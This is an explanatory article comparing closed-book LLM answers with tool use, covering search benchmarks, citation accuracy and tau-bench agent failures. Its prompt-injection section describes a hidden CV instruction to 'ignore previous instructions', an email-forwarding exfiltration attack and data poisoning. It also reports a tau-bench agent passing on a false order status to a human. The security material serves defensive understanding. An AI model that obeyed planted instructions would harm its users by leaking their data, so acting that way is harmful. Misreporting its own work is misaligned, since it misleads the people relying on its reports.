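# Tool use and third-party integrations in language model products compared with closed-book generation

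## Answering from weights and answering with tools

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude provide a chat interface to such a model, which can produce answers in two ways. In closed-book generation, the model uses only the user's prompt and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, without searching or consulting documents. In tool use, the model can also call functions outside itself, such as a web search or a program that sends email. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. A tool run by a company other than the product's maker is a third-party integration.

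Most assistants now combine answers from their weights with tool use, often in a single reply, and a user may have trouble telling which sentences came from which source. A closed-book answer can be false or offensive, but it does nothing further until someone acts on it. An assistant with tools can look up information its weights lack, but it can also spend money, delete files or send the user's email to a stranger.

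### What the weights hold

Language models are trained mostly by guessing words. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model fills the gap more or less at random. Over millions of sentences, the training software adjusts the weights to improve the guesses. Since "right", "around" and "back" are all reasonable endings, some randomness remains in the finished product, and the same question can get different answers.

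Language models learn facts as they learn grammar. A model cannot get good at completing sentences about Franklin Roosevelt's birth unless its weights favour "1882" in the right place. Researchers call facts stored this way parametric knowledge. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) shows how heavily this knowledge depends on the training text. It compares pairs of models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on anonymised text, by asking both factual questions without supplying documents. At three billion parameters (weights), the model trained on ordinary text got 40.3% right on one test and the other got 3.8%. In *NanoKnow* (2026), larger models recalled more closed-book, though every model improved when given a passage containing the answer.

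Some questions have different correct answers at different times, which is a problem for a model that answers from its weights. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested a model with a question about who the secretary of state for Northern Ireland was. It answered James Brokenshire, while the answer key had his successor, Karen Bradley. Each name was correct for some date, and the researchers classed the question as unanswerable without knowing what time it referred to. Weights also stop changing when training ends, so a closed-book model can't learn of a later change of office. Product makers can partly address this by putting the date in the prompt. The format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models opens with a message giving the model's knowledge cutoff and the current date, which are a year apart in the published example.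 This signals to the model that its facts may be old, but doesn't give it any information from the year after the cutoff.

Closed-book answers also come without sources. The model stores a fact across billions of weights, with no record of the document it came from. It can still write a footnote without tools, but it predicts that text as it predicts the rest of the answer, so the cited article may not exist.

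Models invent facts for the same reason. A model computes the next word in the same way whether or not it learned the relevant fact in training, so when it learned the fact only weakly, it can still produce a fluent sentence with a plausible name. Roberts and colleagues wrote that their model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". They added that their training method did not guarantee that a model would learn any given fact, and provided no direct way to correct or remove one afterwards.

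Several other risks need no tools at all:

- **Poisoned training data.** An attacker who gets text into the training set can plant a false claim, or a trigger phrase that changes the model's behaviour long after release.
- **Leaked text.** OpenAI says its models keep no copies of what they train on. OpenAI also concedes, in an explainer on its technology, that models "may occasionally repeat widely quoted content". Both can be true, since weights can reproduce a much-repeated passage without holding a file of it. Personal details that appear many times online can surface in the same way. "Occasionally" comes with no figure attached.
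- **Harmful answers.** Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, list hate speech, stereotypes and polarised content among the known faults of language models, and trace them partly to training on text scraped from the web. Users can also talk a model out of its restrictions, which is known as jailbreaking.

A search tool can do something about old and invented facts. It does very little about these three.

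### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris. The weights hold plenty about the Parisian climate and nothing about this afternoon.

Before the model generates any text, the software adds a tool definition, itself written as text, to the instructions at the start of the prompt. The example in OpenAI's *Function calling* has a name (`get_weather`), a description ("Retrieves current weather for the given location"), and two inputs, a location and units, which must be either Celsius or Fahrenheit. The definition takes up space in the prompt, and developers pay for it as they do for any other input. OpenAI suggests starting with fewer than 20 tools because models choose less accurately when they have many.

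The model now writes a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text:

```json
{"name": "get_weather",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "units": "celsius"}}
```

At this point the model has written two lines and stopped, and no request has been sent to a weather service. In the gpt-oss format, the model ends the call with a special marker, and the software halts generation when the marker appears. The software reads the tool's name and inputs, then runs ordinary code that contacts a weather service, which might return `{"temperature": "25", "unit": "C"}`. The software adds that result to the conversation and runs the model again on the whole text: the definition, the question, the call and the result. The model then writes that it is 25 degrees in Paris. If the task needs more, the model writes another call instead and the software repeats the process.

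Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." When an assistant "sends an email", the model writes the name of a tool, an address and some text, and a separate program sends the email. That program can reject the call, cap the amount of a refund, or ask the user for permission before acting. Software can also force the call into the right format, but a correctly formatted call can still contain the wrong information, such as Paris, Texas, when the user meant Paris, France.

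According to Anthropic, the model receives a tool's definition and its result, but never the tool's code. So if a weather service returns wrong data, or a tool does something its description leaves out, the model may have no text that would reveal the problem.

Most tools for Claude run in the developer's application. For web search, page fetching and a few others, Anthropic's servers run the loop of calls and results, and can complete several searches before the user sees a reply. Every call adds at least one extra round trip, and Anthropic advises developers against using tools for translation, summaries or general knowledge.

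Researchers developed most of these methods before major products adopted them. Roberts and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "closed-book question answering", after exams taken without notes, and showed that an 11-billion-parameter model could compete with systems that looked things up. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to browse by writing commands to search, follow links and quote passages. They started from about 6,000 human demonstrations and required the model to collect references so that people could check its answers. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got similar behaviour from prompting alone, using examples that alternate a written thought, an action such as a Wikipedia lookup, and the result. They examined 50 failures with lookups and 50 without. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without lookups and none of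 those with them. However, useless search results caused 23% of the failures with lookups, and the share caused by reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating a step, was 47% with lookups and 16% without. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model insert trial calls to a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and other tools into its own training text. They kept a call only if including its result made the following words easier to predict, by a set margin, than including no call or the call without its result. After training on the text with the remaining calls, the model wrote calls unprompted, and the software paused generation to fetch each result.

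### Reading, changing, and other people's servers

The most useful distinction among tools is between those that only read information and those that change something. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* gives the example of a calendar integration, which might offer tools to retrieve, create and edit events. Retrieving events only reads, so if the model asks for the wrong week, the user gets a wrong answer, much as in closed-book generation. Creating or editing an event makes a change that remains after the conversation ends, and some changes of this kind, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, are hard or impossible to undo. The form of a call doesn't show which kind it is, because a refund and a weather lookup both consist of a tool name and some inputs.

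Reading is safer than writing, but it still sends data out. A search query goes to the search company, and a request for a web page can carry private data in the address. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues judged the danger from WebGPT's actions very low because it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. They pointed out that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. They wanted the burden of proving safety to grow as models became more capable.

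Third-party tools can read or write data, and in either case another company receives the inputs and sends back text that the assistant's maker did not write. Integrations that access a user's account on another service are often called connectors. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing tools to a model.

Privacy International splits the user's consent into two steps. The user first connects the account, then permits the chatbot to use particular tools on it. The group says the first step gives the connector full access to the service, whatever the user later allows the chatbot to do. That is too strong as a general rule, since Google, for example, lets an outside program ask for read-only access to a mailbox. The group's worry about the second step seems right, because people tire of permission screens and tick the box that says "always".

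### Instructions hidden in data

A model receives both its instructions and its tool results as text. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions into something the model will read through a tool, and the model follows them. The attacker needs somewhere to leave text, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, but doesn't need access to the product or the victim's account. Greshake and colleagues, who introduced the idea in February 2023, expected it to appeal to attackers partly because tampering with a model's training takes more skill, money and control over the model.

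*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate uses a hidden line in a CV to tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter never sees the line, but the model processes it along with the work history and may follow it. Unlike in jailbreaking, where the user tricks the model, the user here is the victim and has typed nothing unusual.

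SQL injection, a problem in older software, looks similar. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that the database can never treat the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the maker's instructions, the user's question, the tool's result and its own earlier words as one sequence, and it processes every part in the same way to predict what comes next.

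The gpt-oss format labels each message with a role and ranks the roles in case instructions conflict, with system instructions at the top and tool output at the bottom. But models learn to follow this ranking in training, and no separate mechanism enforces it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer the source of a passage more from its style than from its label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

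The survey considers it an open research problem whether better training or a different design could produce a model that takes information from an untrusted page without letting the page change its aims or permissions. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. The practical advice is therefore to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to use ordinary software to limit what it can do when that happens.

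For theft, the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced the problem to a checklist. An attacker can steal a user's data through an assistant that combines

1. access to private data,
2. exposure to content that an attacker might have written, and
3. some way to send data out.

Security professionals call this theft data exfiltration. An email assistant that can read and send meets all three conditions on its own, since the inbox is private, anyone can put text into it, and outgoing mail can carry data out. In Willison's example, a stranger emails the assistant, claims that its owner wants all password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address, and asks it to delete the originals. If the model complies, the stranger can start taking over the owner's other accounts. Each call would be an ordinary request that the owner might have made on another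 day.

The three conditions can come from different tools. Privacy International mentions a demonstration in which a malicious calendar invitation exposed emails through a user's Google Calendar and Gmail connectors. Data can also leave by less obvious routes, such as loading an image from a web address or offering the user a link to click. By mid-2025 Willison had listed attacks of this type on Google Bard, Slack, Amazon Q and about a dozen other products. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route out, which left the model just as susceptible to malicious instructions. That works when a product's maker controls every tool in it, but a user who adds tools from several companies can recreate the three conditions even if none of those companies made a mistake.

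The checklist covers only data theft. The candidate with the doctored CV steals no data and needs no way to send any. An assistant that can only delete files meets just one or two of the conditions, but a hidden instruction can still make it empty the folder.

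## The same questions answered with and without web search

Web search can only fix mistakes that a model makes without it, and these have several causes. Some facts appear too rarely in the training text for a model to learn them. Developers then grade models in ways that encourage guessing over answering "I don't know." A surprising share of errors occur even though the model's weights contain the fact.

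### Rare facts, guessing and failed recall

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Birthdays are hard because nothing else predicts them. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has read enough text can spell a word it has seldom met, but other people's birthdays contain no clue to Kalai's. The researchers turn this into a mathematical bound by comparing two tasks. One is writing true statements. The other is sorting true statements from plausible false ones, in a pile with equal numbers of each. A language model can do the sorting because it gives every statement a probability, so one can label a statement true whenever its probability passes a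 cutoff. They prove that, roughly,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

The exact version subtracts two corrections, both small for facts like birthdays. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The second is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, as they roughly do after the first stage of training. If the training text gives a model no way to tell true birthdays from false ones, the model will write some false ones, even when the text contains no errors.

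For arbitrary facts, the bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model straight after that training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Single appearances matter because a text in which many birthdays appear only once probably omits many others. *NanoKnow* found a similar pattern in small models of about two billion weights. Their closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answer appeared in more than 50 training documents as on questions whose answer appeared in one to five.

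A model that always replied "I don't know" would make none of these errors. Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce made-up answers, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests work against this effort. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

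OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, shows the effect with two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model was two points more accurate, but if a point were subtracted for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

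Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself. The instructions would name a confidence level *t* and ask the model to answer only above it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer costs 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points at 0.9. A model that is 80% sure can therefore expect to gain 0.2 points by answering under the 0.75 rule and to lose a full point under the 0.9 rule. Ordinary grading is the case where *t* is zero, and there any guess beats silence. Search doesn't remove that incentive. When a search turns up nothing convincing, a model that wants a high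 score on an ordinary test should still guess.

A model can answer a question wrongly even when its weights hold the fact. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, tested for this at Google with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model's weights held a fact by giving it text resembling the original passage and having it fill in the missing part. They tested recall with ordinary questions, asked in several wordings and from both directions. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly. When the models wrote out reasoning first, they still missed 11–12%. Rare facts were in the weights nearly as often as popular ones, but the models had more trouble recalling them.

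The two accounts are more compatible than they first seem. Facts from Wikipedia have probably appeared on many other pages too, unlike a birthday that appeared once, so near-complete storage of Wikipedia is weak evidence that a model has stored a local shop's opening hours. The fill-in test may also count some good guesses as stored facts, since the surrounding passage contains hints that a bare question doesn't. But for well-documented facts, a search result may often help a model recall something it has already stored. Calderon and Yona found that models that struggled to answer a reversed question could usually pick the answer out of a list.

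### The two FACTS tests

Google's researchers also run a public set of tests that includes a closed-book part and a part that allows search (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). The closed-book part, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 short questions on subjects that many users ask about. One question is who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer. To make the test hard, the researchers kept only questions that five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) had all got wrong.

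FACTS Search has 1,884 different questions, most of which need several facts. One asks for the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave. The researchers removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Gemini models grade the answers in both parts. Cheng and colleagues checked the closed-book grading against a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the rankings stayed the same.

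| Model | Parametric: correct | Parametric: declined | Search: correct | Search: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 22.5% |

Claude 4.5 Opus scored 43 points higher on the test with search than on the one without, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored less than one point higher. These gaps don't measure how much search helps, because the tests use different questions and their filters make them hard in different ways. For one group of Search questions, the researchers removed everything that Gemini could answer with search. The paper compares results on the same questions with and without search for only one group, which refers to people indirectly, asking for the birthplace of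 "Yoko Ono's spouse" instead of John Lennon's. Gemini models of the time got 30% of these right with search off and 38% with it on.

More recent standings are patchy. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) for 25 March listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as leading both parts, with 85.56% on Search and 78.93% on Parametric. A later issue reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had retaken the Parametric lead with 63.21%, which is impossible if the earlier figure was right. The later report looks wrong, since Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 76.4%, but neither Parametric figure is strong evidence.

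### Experiments that switch search on and off

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) measured what search adds by giving models the same questions with and without it. The questions covered 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported by any of the models' makers. The facts included footballers' clubs, company revenues, deaths and warnings on drug labels. In the main test, models judged whether statements such as "Bernardo Silva plays for Real Madrid CF" were accurate. They saw a current and an outdated version of each statement.

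For each fact, seven model set-ups in the search condition received the same list of ten results, which always included the page with the right answer. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, was also run with its own live search. The first two columns of figures below cover the true-or-false statements, and the last two cover every type of question in the study.

| Model | Correct, closed-book | Correct, with search | Searches with no page opened | Answers whose cited page contradicts them |
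|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, live search | 55.7% | 97.5% | 53.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.6% | 89.6% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6% | 93.8% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.0% | 93.1% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.1% | 92.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| gemma-4-31b | 45.7% | 77.2% | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| gemma-4-31b, with reasoning | 47.6% | 77.5% | 56.5% | 6.4% |
| qwen3-8b | 58.4% | 85.4% | 76.0% | 9.4% |

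With the fixed list, search raised accuracy by between 27.0 points (qwen3-8b) and 42.1 points (gpt-oss-120b). About half the statements were true, so the closed-book scores are close to chance. If anything, the percentages understate the improvement, because they exclude replies in which the model declined to judge, which were more common without search. Live search raised Luna's correct verdicts from 192 to 432. Open questions, such as which club Silva plays for, are harder to answer correctly by guessing. Luna got 23.3% of those right closed-book and 91.8% with the fixed list.

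These gains are near the upper end of what search can do, because Walters and colleagues chose facts that the weights were very unlikely to contain. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) took the same approach with 335 much harder questions. Each takes several steps to solve and depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the researchers built the test. All the models scored below 2% closed-book, while the eleven tested with search scored between 28.0% and 43.2%. People with a search engine, who had to try for at least two hours before giving up, solved 31%.

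By contrast, some models could answer many questions on BrowseComp, an older test of the same kind, without search. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right at least once in four closed-book attempts, and search added 28.5 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro started at 20.4% and gained 49.4 points. Much of a high score on an older search test can therefore come from memory.

Search can also make up for a model's smaller size. Yandex's Alice AI Team (2026) found in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* that a smaller model with search did substantially better on short factual questions than a larger model without it. The team then collected web pages that helped with the questions and found that more than 60% of them were missing from its training data. Some had never been collected, and the team's filters had removed others. Missing knowledge therefore looks like a bigger problem here than in Google's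 study, though other pages in the training data may have contained the same facts.

A model can answer a question incorrectly even when it has a page containing the right answer. In *NanoKnow*, two models with 2.2 billion weights still missed about half of one set of questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The far larger models in current products still have this problem, but to a lesser degree.

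### Pages that models find and do not read

A search tool first returns a list of titles, addresses and snippets, which are short extracts from each page. To read more, the model has to make another call to open the page, and often it doesn't. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked a model with live search whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing PayPal's own website. But Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, and the model had relied on an outdated article.

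Across the seven set-ups with the fixed list, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model opened no page, against 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. Sport was the worst subject, and among the open-weight models, 20.2% of sports answers from snippets alone were out of date. This is partly because 72% of the sports lists showed the player's current club somewhere in the snippets and 70% showed the old one, so a model that reads only snippets often has to choose between the two. Only 8% of the drug label lists contained the new wording in a snippet, so the model usually had to open the label and find the right clause.

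Luna opened no pages in 53.6% of its live searches and still had the best score on the true-or-false statements, so skipping pages isn't always a mistake. Weaker models also tended to open fewer pages, so the link between snippets and errors could partly reflect differences between the models. Walters and colleagues tested this more directly with 50 outdated statements about athletes. When gemma-4-31b had to find the right page in the list, it accepted 14 of the 50 statements, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the same page in the prompt, it accepted none. For gpt-oss-20b, the count fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. The smallest model, qwen3-8b, improved only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so it sometimes repeated an athlete's old club even with the correct page in its prompt.

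To look for an explanation of qwen3-8b's failures, the researchers estimated which answer was ahead at each of the layers through which the model processes text. The new club from the page led at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. The page had some influence, but not enough to displace what the model had learned in training. In a related test, repeating the full question after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 failed checks.

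Careful reading doesn't help when the page itself is wrong. Walters and colleagues warn that someone could spread a falsehood by getting it into a snippet, since a model may repeat the snippet without checking the page. Pages can also contain hostile instructions, which are a separate problem.

### What a citation is worth

Links under an answer make it look checked, so Walters and colleagues compared each answer with the page it cited and had a person confirm every disagreement. With the fixed list, the share of answers contradicted by the cited page ranged from 1.0% for Luna to 9.4% for qwen3-8b.

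Those averages understate the risk when an answer is wrong. When models gave an up-to-date answer to an open question and cited a source, the source contradicted the answer in 6 of 694 cases. When the answer was out of date, the source contradicted it in 27 of 33 cases, so clicking the link would have exposed most of the outdated answers. In another task, models had to find the one outdated line in a list of otherwise true statements about a person or a drug. They cited a contradicting page 1.4% of the time when they got it right and 58% of the time when they got it wrong.

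The test would not have exposed all of them, because it compares the citation with the reply and not with the current facts, so an outdated page that agrees with an outdated answer passes. A citation can also support an answer that the model didn't get from it. Walters and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jonas Wallat and others, who distinguished whether a source supports an answer from whether the model used that source to reach it. With one open model and deliberately altered documents, Wallat's group found that up to 57% of citations were attached to answers that the model had reached some other way. The set-up was artificial, so the figure shouldn't be applied to commercial products.

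### When searching makes answers worse

The clearest result against search comes from Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked models to estimate statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness, then repeated 25 questions from each of four datasets with web search. The estimate with search was closer only 39.8% of the time, which would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.009). Search increased Claude Sonnet's median error by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's median error roughly halved, but on only 32 matched answers, too few to rule out chance.

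Hobor and colleagues suggest that search disrupts models that already know the subject well. This explanation fits Gemini Pro but fits Claude Sonnet less well, since Sonnet's median error in the main experiment was 79.6% of the true value, compared with 70.6% for GPT-5.2 at the same reasoning setting. The choice of questions may matter more. The researchers deliberately asked for figures that they had calculated from raw data and that no published source stated. A search could find only related figures, for another country, year or definition, and these may have skewed the estimates. The experiment was small and the researchers call it preliminary, but people often ask assistants for such figures.

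Two other experiments show that unhelpful results lower models' scores. The Alice AI Team gave models factual questions together with related documents that did not contain the answer. Scores fell by 30–40% in relative terms, and training on examples with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. *LiveBrowseComp* used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents and removed every document that supported a correct answer. Six models averaged 26.1% closed-book but only 6.2% when they could search the remaining documents. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

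The team explains the fall by saying that models search mainly to confirm their own guesses and struggle when they can't. More than half of the queries did come from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had read. But some of the fall could also come from models dropping correct guesses because they couldn't confirm them. Users would often want this, but a test that counts only correct answers gives no credit for it.

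### When search pays off

A simple formula connects these results. Let *r* be the share of questions for which search finds the evidence, *u* the model's accuracy when it does, and *c* the model's closed-book accuracy. Then

accuracy with search = *r* × *u* + (1 − *r*) × *c*

Suppose that search finds the evidence for 90% of questions, that the model answers 85% of those correctly, and that it answers the rest at its closed-book accuracy. Search then raises the accuracy of a model that scores 0.40 closed-book to 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.805, a gain of 40.5 points. It lowers the accuracy of a model that scores 0.90 closed-book to 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.855, a loss of 4.5 points.

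Subtracting *c* from both sides gives the change in accuracy as *r* × (*u* − *c*). Search therefore helps only if the model does better with the evidence than from memory, and *r* scales the gain or loss. This helps explain Anthropic's advice, mentioned earlier, to skip tools for general knowledge. In the experiment with 225 changed facts, the right page was always on the list, so *r* was close to 1. That makes accuracy on open questions, between 85.8% and 95.4%, a fair estimate of *u*.

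On *LiveBrowseComp*, *c* is nearly zero, so *r* × *u* is between 0.28 and 0.43. We can't tell from the scores which of the two is low. But in the related test with the fixed library, the four models whose searches the team traced used supporting evidence less than a third of the time after retrieving it, so reading seems to be at least part of the problem. A model also has to search to find the evidence. Walters and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sahil Kale in which four models searched on 87.5–93.9% of the questions that required it.

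The formula assumes that a failed search leaves closed-book accuracy unchanged. The experiment with the missing documents contradicts this, since accuracy fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. To allow for it, replace *c* in the last term with *f*, the model's accuracy after a failed search. Search then helps only when

*r* > (*c* − *f*) / (*u* − *f*)

If a model scores 0.26 closed-book (*c*), 0.06 after a failed search (*f*) and 0.85 with the evidence (*u*), search improves its accuracy only when it finds the evidence for more than about a quarter of the questions. A stronger model has less to gain and can need a much higher success rate. If it scores 0.80 closed-book, 0.60 after a failed search and 0.85 with the evidence, search has to find the evidence more than 80% of the time to improve its accuracy.

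## Errors in multi-step tool tasks: tau-bench and its successors

Assistants use tools to carry out tasks as well as to answer questions. A task such as rebooking a flight takes several tool calls, with later calls depending on the results of earlier ones, so small error rates compound. If an assistant got each call right 97% of the time and any wrong call made the task fail, it would complete 91% of three-call tasks but only 54% of twenty-call tasks. Real assistants notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the only way to know how often they succeed is to test them on whole tasks.

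*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on multi-step customer service tasks for an online shop or an airline. Tau stands for "tool-agent-user", and an agent is a model that keeps making tool calls and writing replies until a job is finished.

### How tau-bench works

A second language model plays the customer. Its private instructions specify who the customer is, what they want and which options they prefer. One customer, for example, is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The simulated customer reveals the request over the course of the conversation and can't see the agent's tool calls.

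The agent's prompt contains the company's policy. In the shop, the agent must identify the customer, describe any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. It may transfer the customer to a human only if it can't handle the request itself.

The agent's tools read and change a database. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and seven of its 15 tools change data. The airline has 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and six of its 13 tools change data. The tools' code enforces some rules. For example, the shop's exchange tool returns an error if the replacement is out of stock. The agent alone is responsible for following the others. The airline's policy forbids changing basic economy flights, but the software will make the change if the agent requests it.

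When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct outcome and checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund. The agent passes only if both are right. The comparison requires each task to have a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues wrote instructions that settled every choice the customer might face. They ran each task repeatedly with GPT-4 Turbo to find ambiguities, and ended up with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

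Tau-bench's check of the final database is quick and needs no human judge, but it misses some failures. An agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by returning an item without asking for confirmation. The check can also reject a reasonable solution. The airline's policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, but it does allow cabin upgrades, so an agent might upgrade a passenger and then change the flight. If the task's author expected a refusal, that agent would fail.

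### A failed exchange, call by call

In one retail task, a customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items from a delivered order. He wants a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. If no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight is available, he will take one with no backlight. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o made these calls:

1. `find_user_id_by_name_zip`: The customer didn't want to share an email address, so the agent searched by name and postcode. It found the right account. A wrong match would have exposed another customer's orders.
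2. `get_order_details`: The result listed five items and gave the order's status as "delivered", which meant that the customer could exchange them.
3. `get_product_details`: The result listed 20 versions of the keyboard. The one the customer wanted was out of stock. The agent read this correctly and offered two alternatives, and the customer chose the one with no backlight.
4. `exchange_delivered_order_items`: The customer confirmed, and the agent exchanged the keyboard alone. The call succeeded and changed the order's status to "exchange requested".
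5. `get_product_details`: The customer brought up the thermostat, and the agent found a suitable one in stock.
6. `exchange_delivered_order_items`: The customer confirmed again, but the tool returned an error because the order no longer had the status "delivered".
7. `transfer_to_human_agents`: The agent passed the case to a human, with a note saying that the order's status was "delivered".

The task failed on the fourth call, when the agent used the exchange tool too early. The policy allows the agent to use that tool only once per order and requires it to collect all the items first. The customer had mentioned "a couple of exchanges" in the opening message. The software didn't reject the call because every input was valid.

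The note in the last call was also wrong, because the fourth call had returned the new status. A human taking over would have started with false information about an order that was now half exchanged.

### Succeeding every time

A company that handles thousands of similar requests needs an agent that succeeds consistently. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. That suits code, since a programmer can test several attempts and discard the failures, but an agent cancelling a passenger's flight for an airline has to get it right the first time.

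Suppose that an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and that its attempts are independent. Then

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

so it completes all eight attempts only 43% of the time. By contrast, pass@8 is almost 100%.

Researchers don't know an agent's true success rate, so they run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They estimate pass^k as

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The estimate is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 possible groups of eight, and nine of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 20%. With ten successes it would be 100%. Single estimates are rough, but they average out to the right value.

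The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally difficult. If an agent always succeeds at half the tasks and succeeds at the other half 80% of the time, its average is 90%, but its pass^8 is 58%. If it always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and never at the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. For a given average, differences in difficulty can only raise pass^k, because they concentrate the failures in fewer tasks, so more sets of k attempts contain no failure.

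GPT-4o completed 61.2% of tau-bench's retail tasks on average. If all the tasks had been equally difficult for it, its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight trials, would have been about 2%. The measured figure was just under 25%, so it must have done some tasks quite reliably and others hardly ever. A company could use such an agent safely if it knew in advance which requests the agent would handle reliably.

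Repeated runs of a task in tau-bench start from the same database and the same customer instructions. In the 2024 experiments, the agent's settings left little randomness in its choice of words, so most of the variation between runs came from the simulated customer's wording. Real customers with the same problem differ more than these runs do. Failures can also be linked across real customers, since a faulty tool affects everyone who needs it.

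### Types of error

Yao and colleagues examined 115 retail runs by GPT-4o, of which 40 failed. Mistakes in the customer's instructions caused four of these failures. In 55% of the other 36 failures, the agent used wrong inputs or gave the customer wrong information. It made a wrong decision about the rules in 25% and completed only part of the request in 19%.

These categories cover only failures that tau-bench's check can detect. The table below uses a broader classification.

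| Error | Example | Would tau-bench's check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Returning an item that the customer wanted to exchange | Yes |
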